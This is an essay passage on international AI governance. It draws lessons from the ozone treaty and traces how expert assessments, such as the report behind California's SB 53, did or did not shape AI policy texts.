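Ozone negotiators could compare very different chemicals because they had an agreed measure of harm. The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a number for its effect on ozone relative to CFC-11, which counts as 1. Halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, counts as 10, so ten tonnes of it do as much damage as 100 tonnes of CFC-11. Governments can multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its number, add up the results and set a limit on the total.

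Nobody can add up the harms of AI this way. A committee would have to decide how many break-ins at hospitals equal one convincing deepfake before an election, and how much weight to give a small chance of losing control of a model. Test scores can't replace such a total because they measure what a model can do, and the harm also depends on who uses it and how well others protect themselves.

Scientists can check the atmosphere without asking permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after the 2018 report. Scientists have no comparable way to detect a dangerous AI model inside a company's data centre.

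The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the ozone treaty despite their Cold War rivalry, but neither expected refrigerants to add much to its military power. A government that secretly kept developing AI while others waited could gain better weapons, stronger cyberattacks and a faster-growing economy. It would therefore have much more to gain from breaking an agreement than it would with ozone, and it would be less likely to get caught.

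Industry experts also have different incentives with AI than they had with CFCs. A company that used CFCs as a solvent could replace them and keep selling the same circuit boards. For an AI developer, the capability that worries governments may be the product itself. The company in the invented case cannot easily remove its model's ability to find flaws without making it less useful to the people who fix them.

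Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination on AI will be feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The ozone case supports this in part. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole, but they tightened it quickly because the panels and the procedure for revising limits already existed.

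Scheduled revision is the part of the ozone system that AI negotiators could copy most easily. Suppose several governments agreed that developers must wait 30 days between warning software makers and releasing a model that can find flaws in their software. Every six months, a panel that included developers, software makers and hospital security staff would report how long repairs took. Governments could then change the waiting period without negotiating a new treaty. They would need only records of when hospitals installed the fixes, rather than one overall measure of AI's harms.

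### Citation and influence

Citations are an unreliable sign of an assessment's influence, because officials may cite one to justify a decision they have already made or be persuaded by one they never cite. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Mitchell, Clark and colleagues found that many such assessments had little direct effect on policy. The more influential ones usually involved years of exchange between experts and the people who would use the findings, and this exchange mattered more than the published report. The ozone committees fit this pattern.

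Comparing drafts is one way to tell whether an expert assessment influenced a text or was only cited in it. If the text moved closer to a finding after the finding was published, and nothing else explains the change better, the assessment probably had some influence. Few AI assessments clearly meet these conditions.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is the closest example of a government acting on expert findings. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. At that time, SB 53 was mainly about protecting whistleblowers and building a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the report, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added requirements for large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The experts had recommended greater transparency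 and incident reporting, and the law refers to their work in its opening findings.

Wiener had wanted rules for large developers before the experts wrote anything, so they probably did not change his mind about the danger. The experts seem to have influenced which rules he chose, and perhaps whether Governor Newsom would sign them. It also helped that Newsom had asked for the advice himself and that a bill was already before the legislature.

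The British research on AI security behind ETSI's standard is another good example. The change of definition in the AI Act also counts, though legislators took wording from the OECD rather than a finding about risk.

There is much less evidence that states act on the major international assessments. Texts from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 mention the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, but that version had come out only days earlier, when diplomats had probably settled most of the wording. No particular provision in a G7 declaration, binding law or published standard appears to be based on the report. It may have had influence that is harder to trace. Bengio, for example, chaired the report while helping to write the EU's code of practice, and could have used ideas from the report in the code without citing it.

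The French presidency added loss of control to the G7's list of risks in October 2026, a month after the UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The addition could have been a response to the brief, but the presidency did not include the Panel among the sources it wanted to use. Ministers could also have read about the break-in in the news, so the incident itself is the simpler explanation.

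In the successful cases, experts tended to work closely with someone who could act on their advice. Government testing institutes often have this kind of relationship in their own countries, and a G7 presidency can create one by asking for a report before a summit, as France did on economic imbalances. Independent scientists and the UN Panel reach more countries, but no particular minister has to respond to them.

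The Panel's best opportunity comes in May 2027, when governments are due to negotiate common understandings at the Global Dialogue in New York. If the co-chairs publish successive drafts, outsiders can see which sentences changed after the Panel presented its findings and which delegations asked for the changes.
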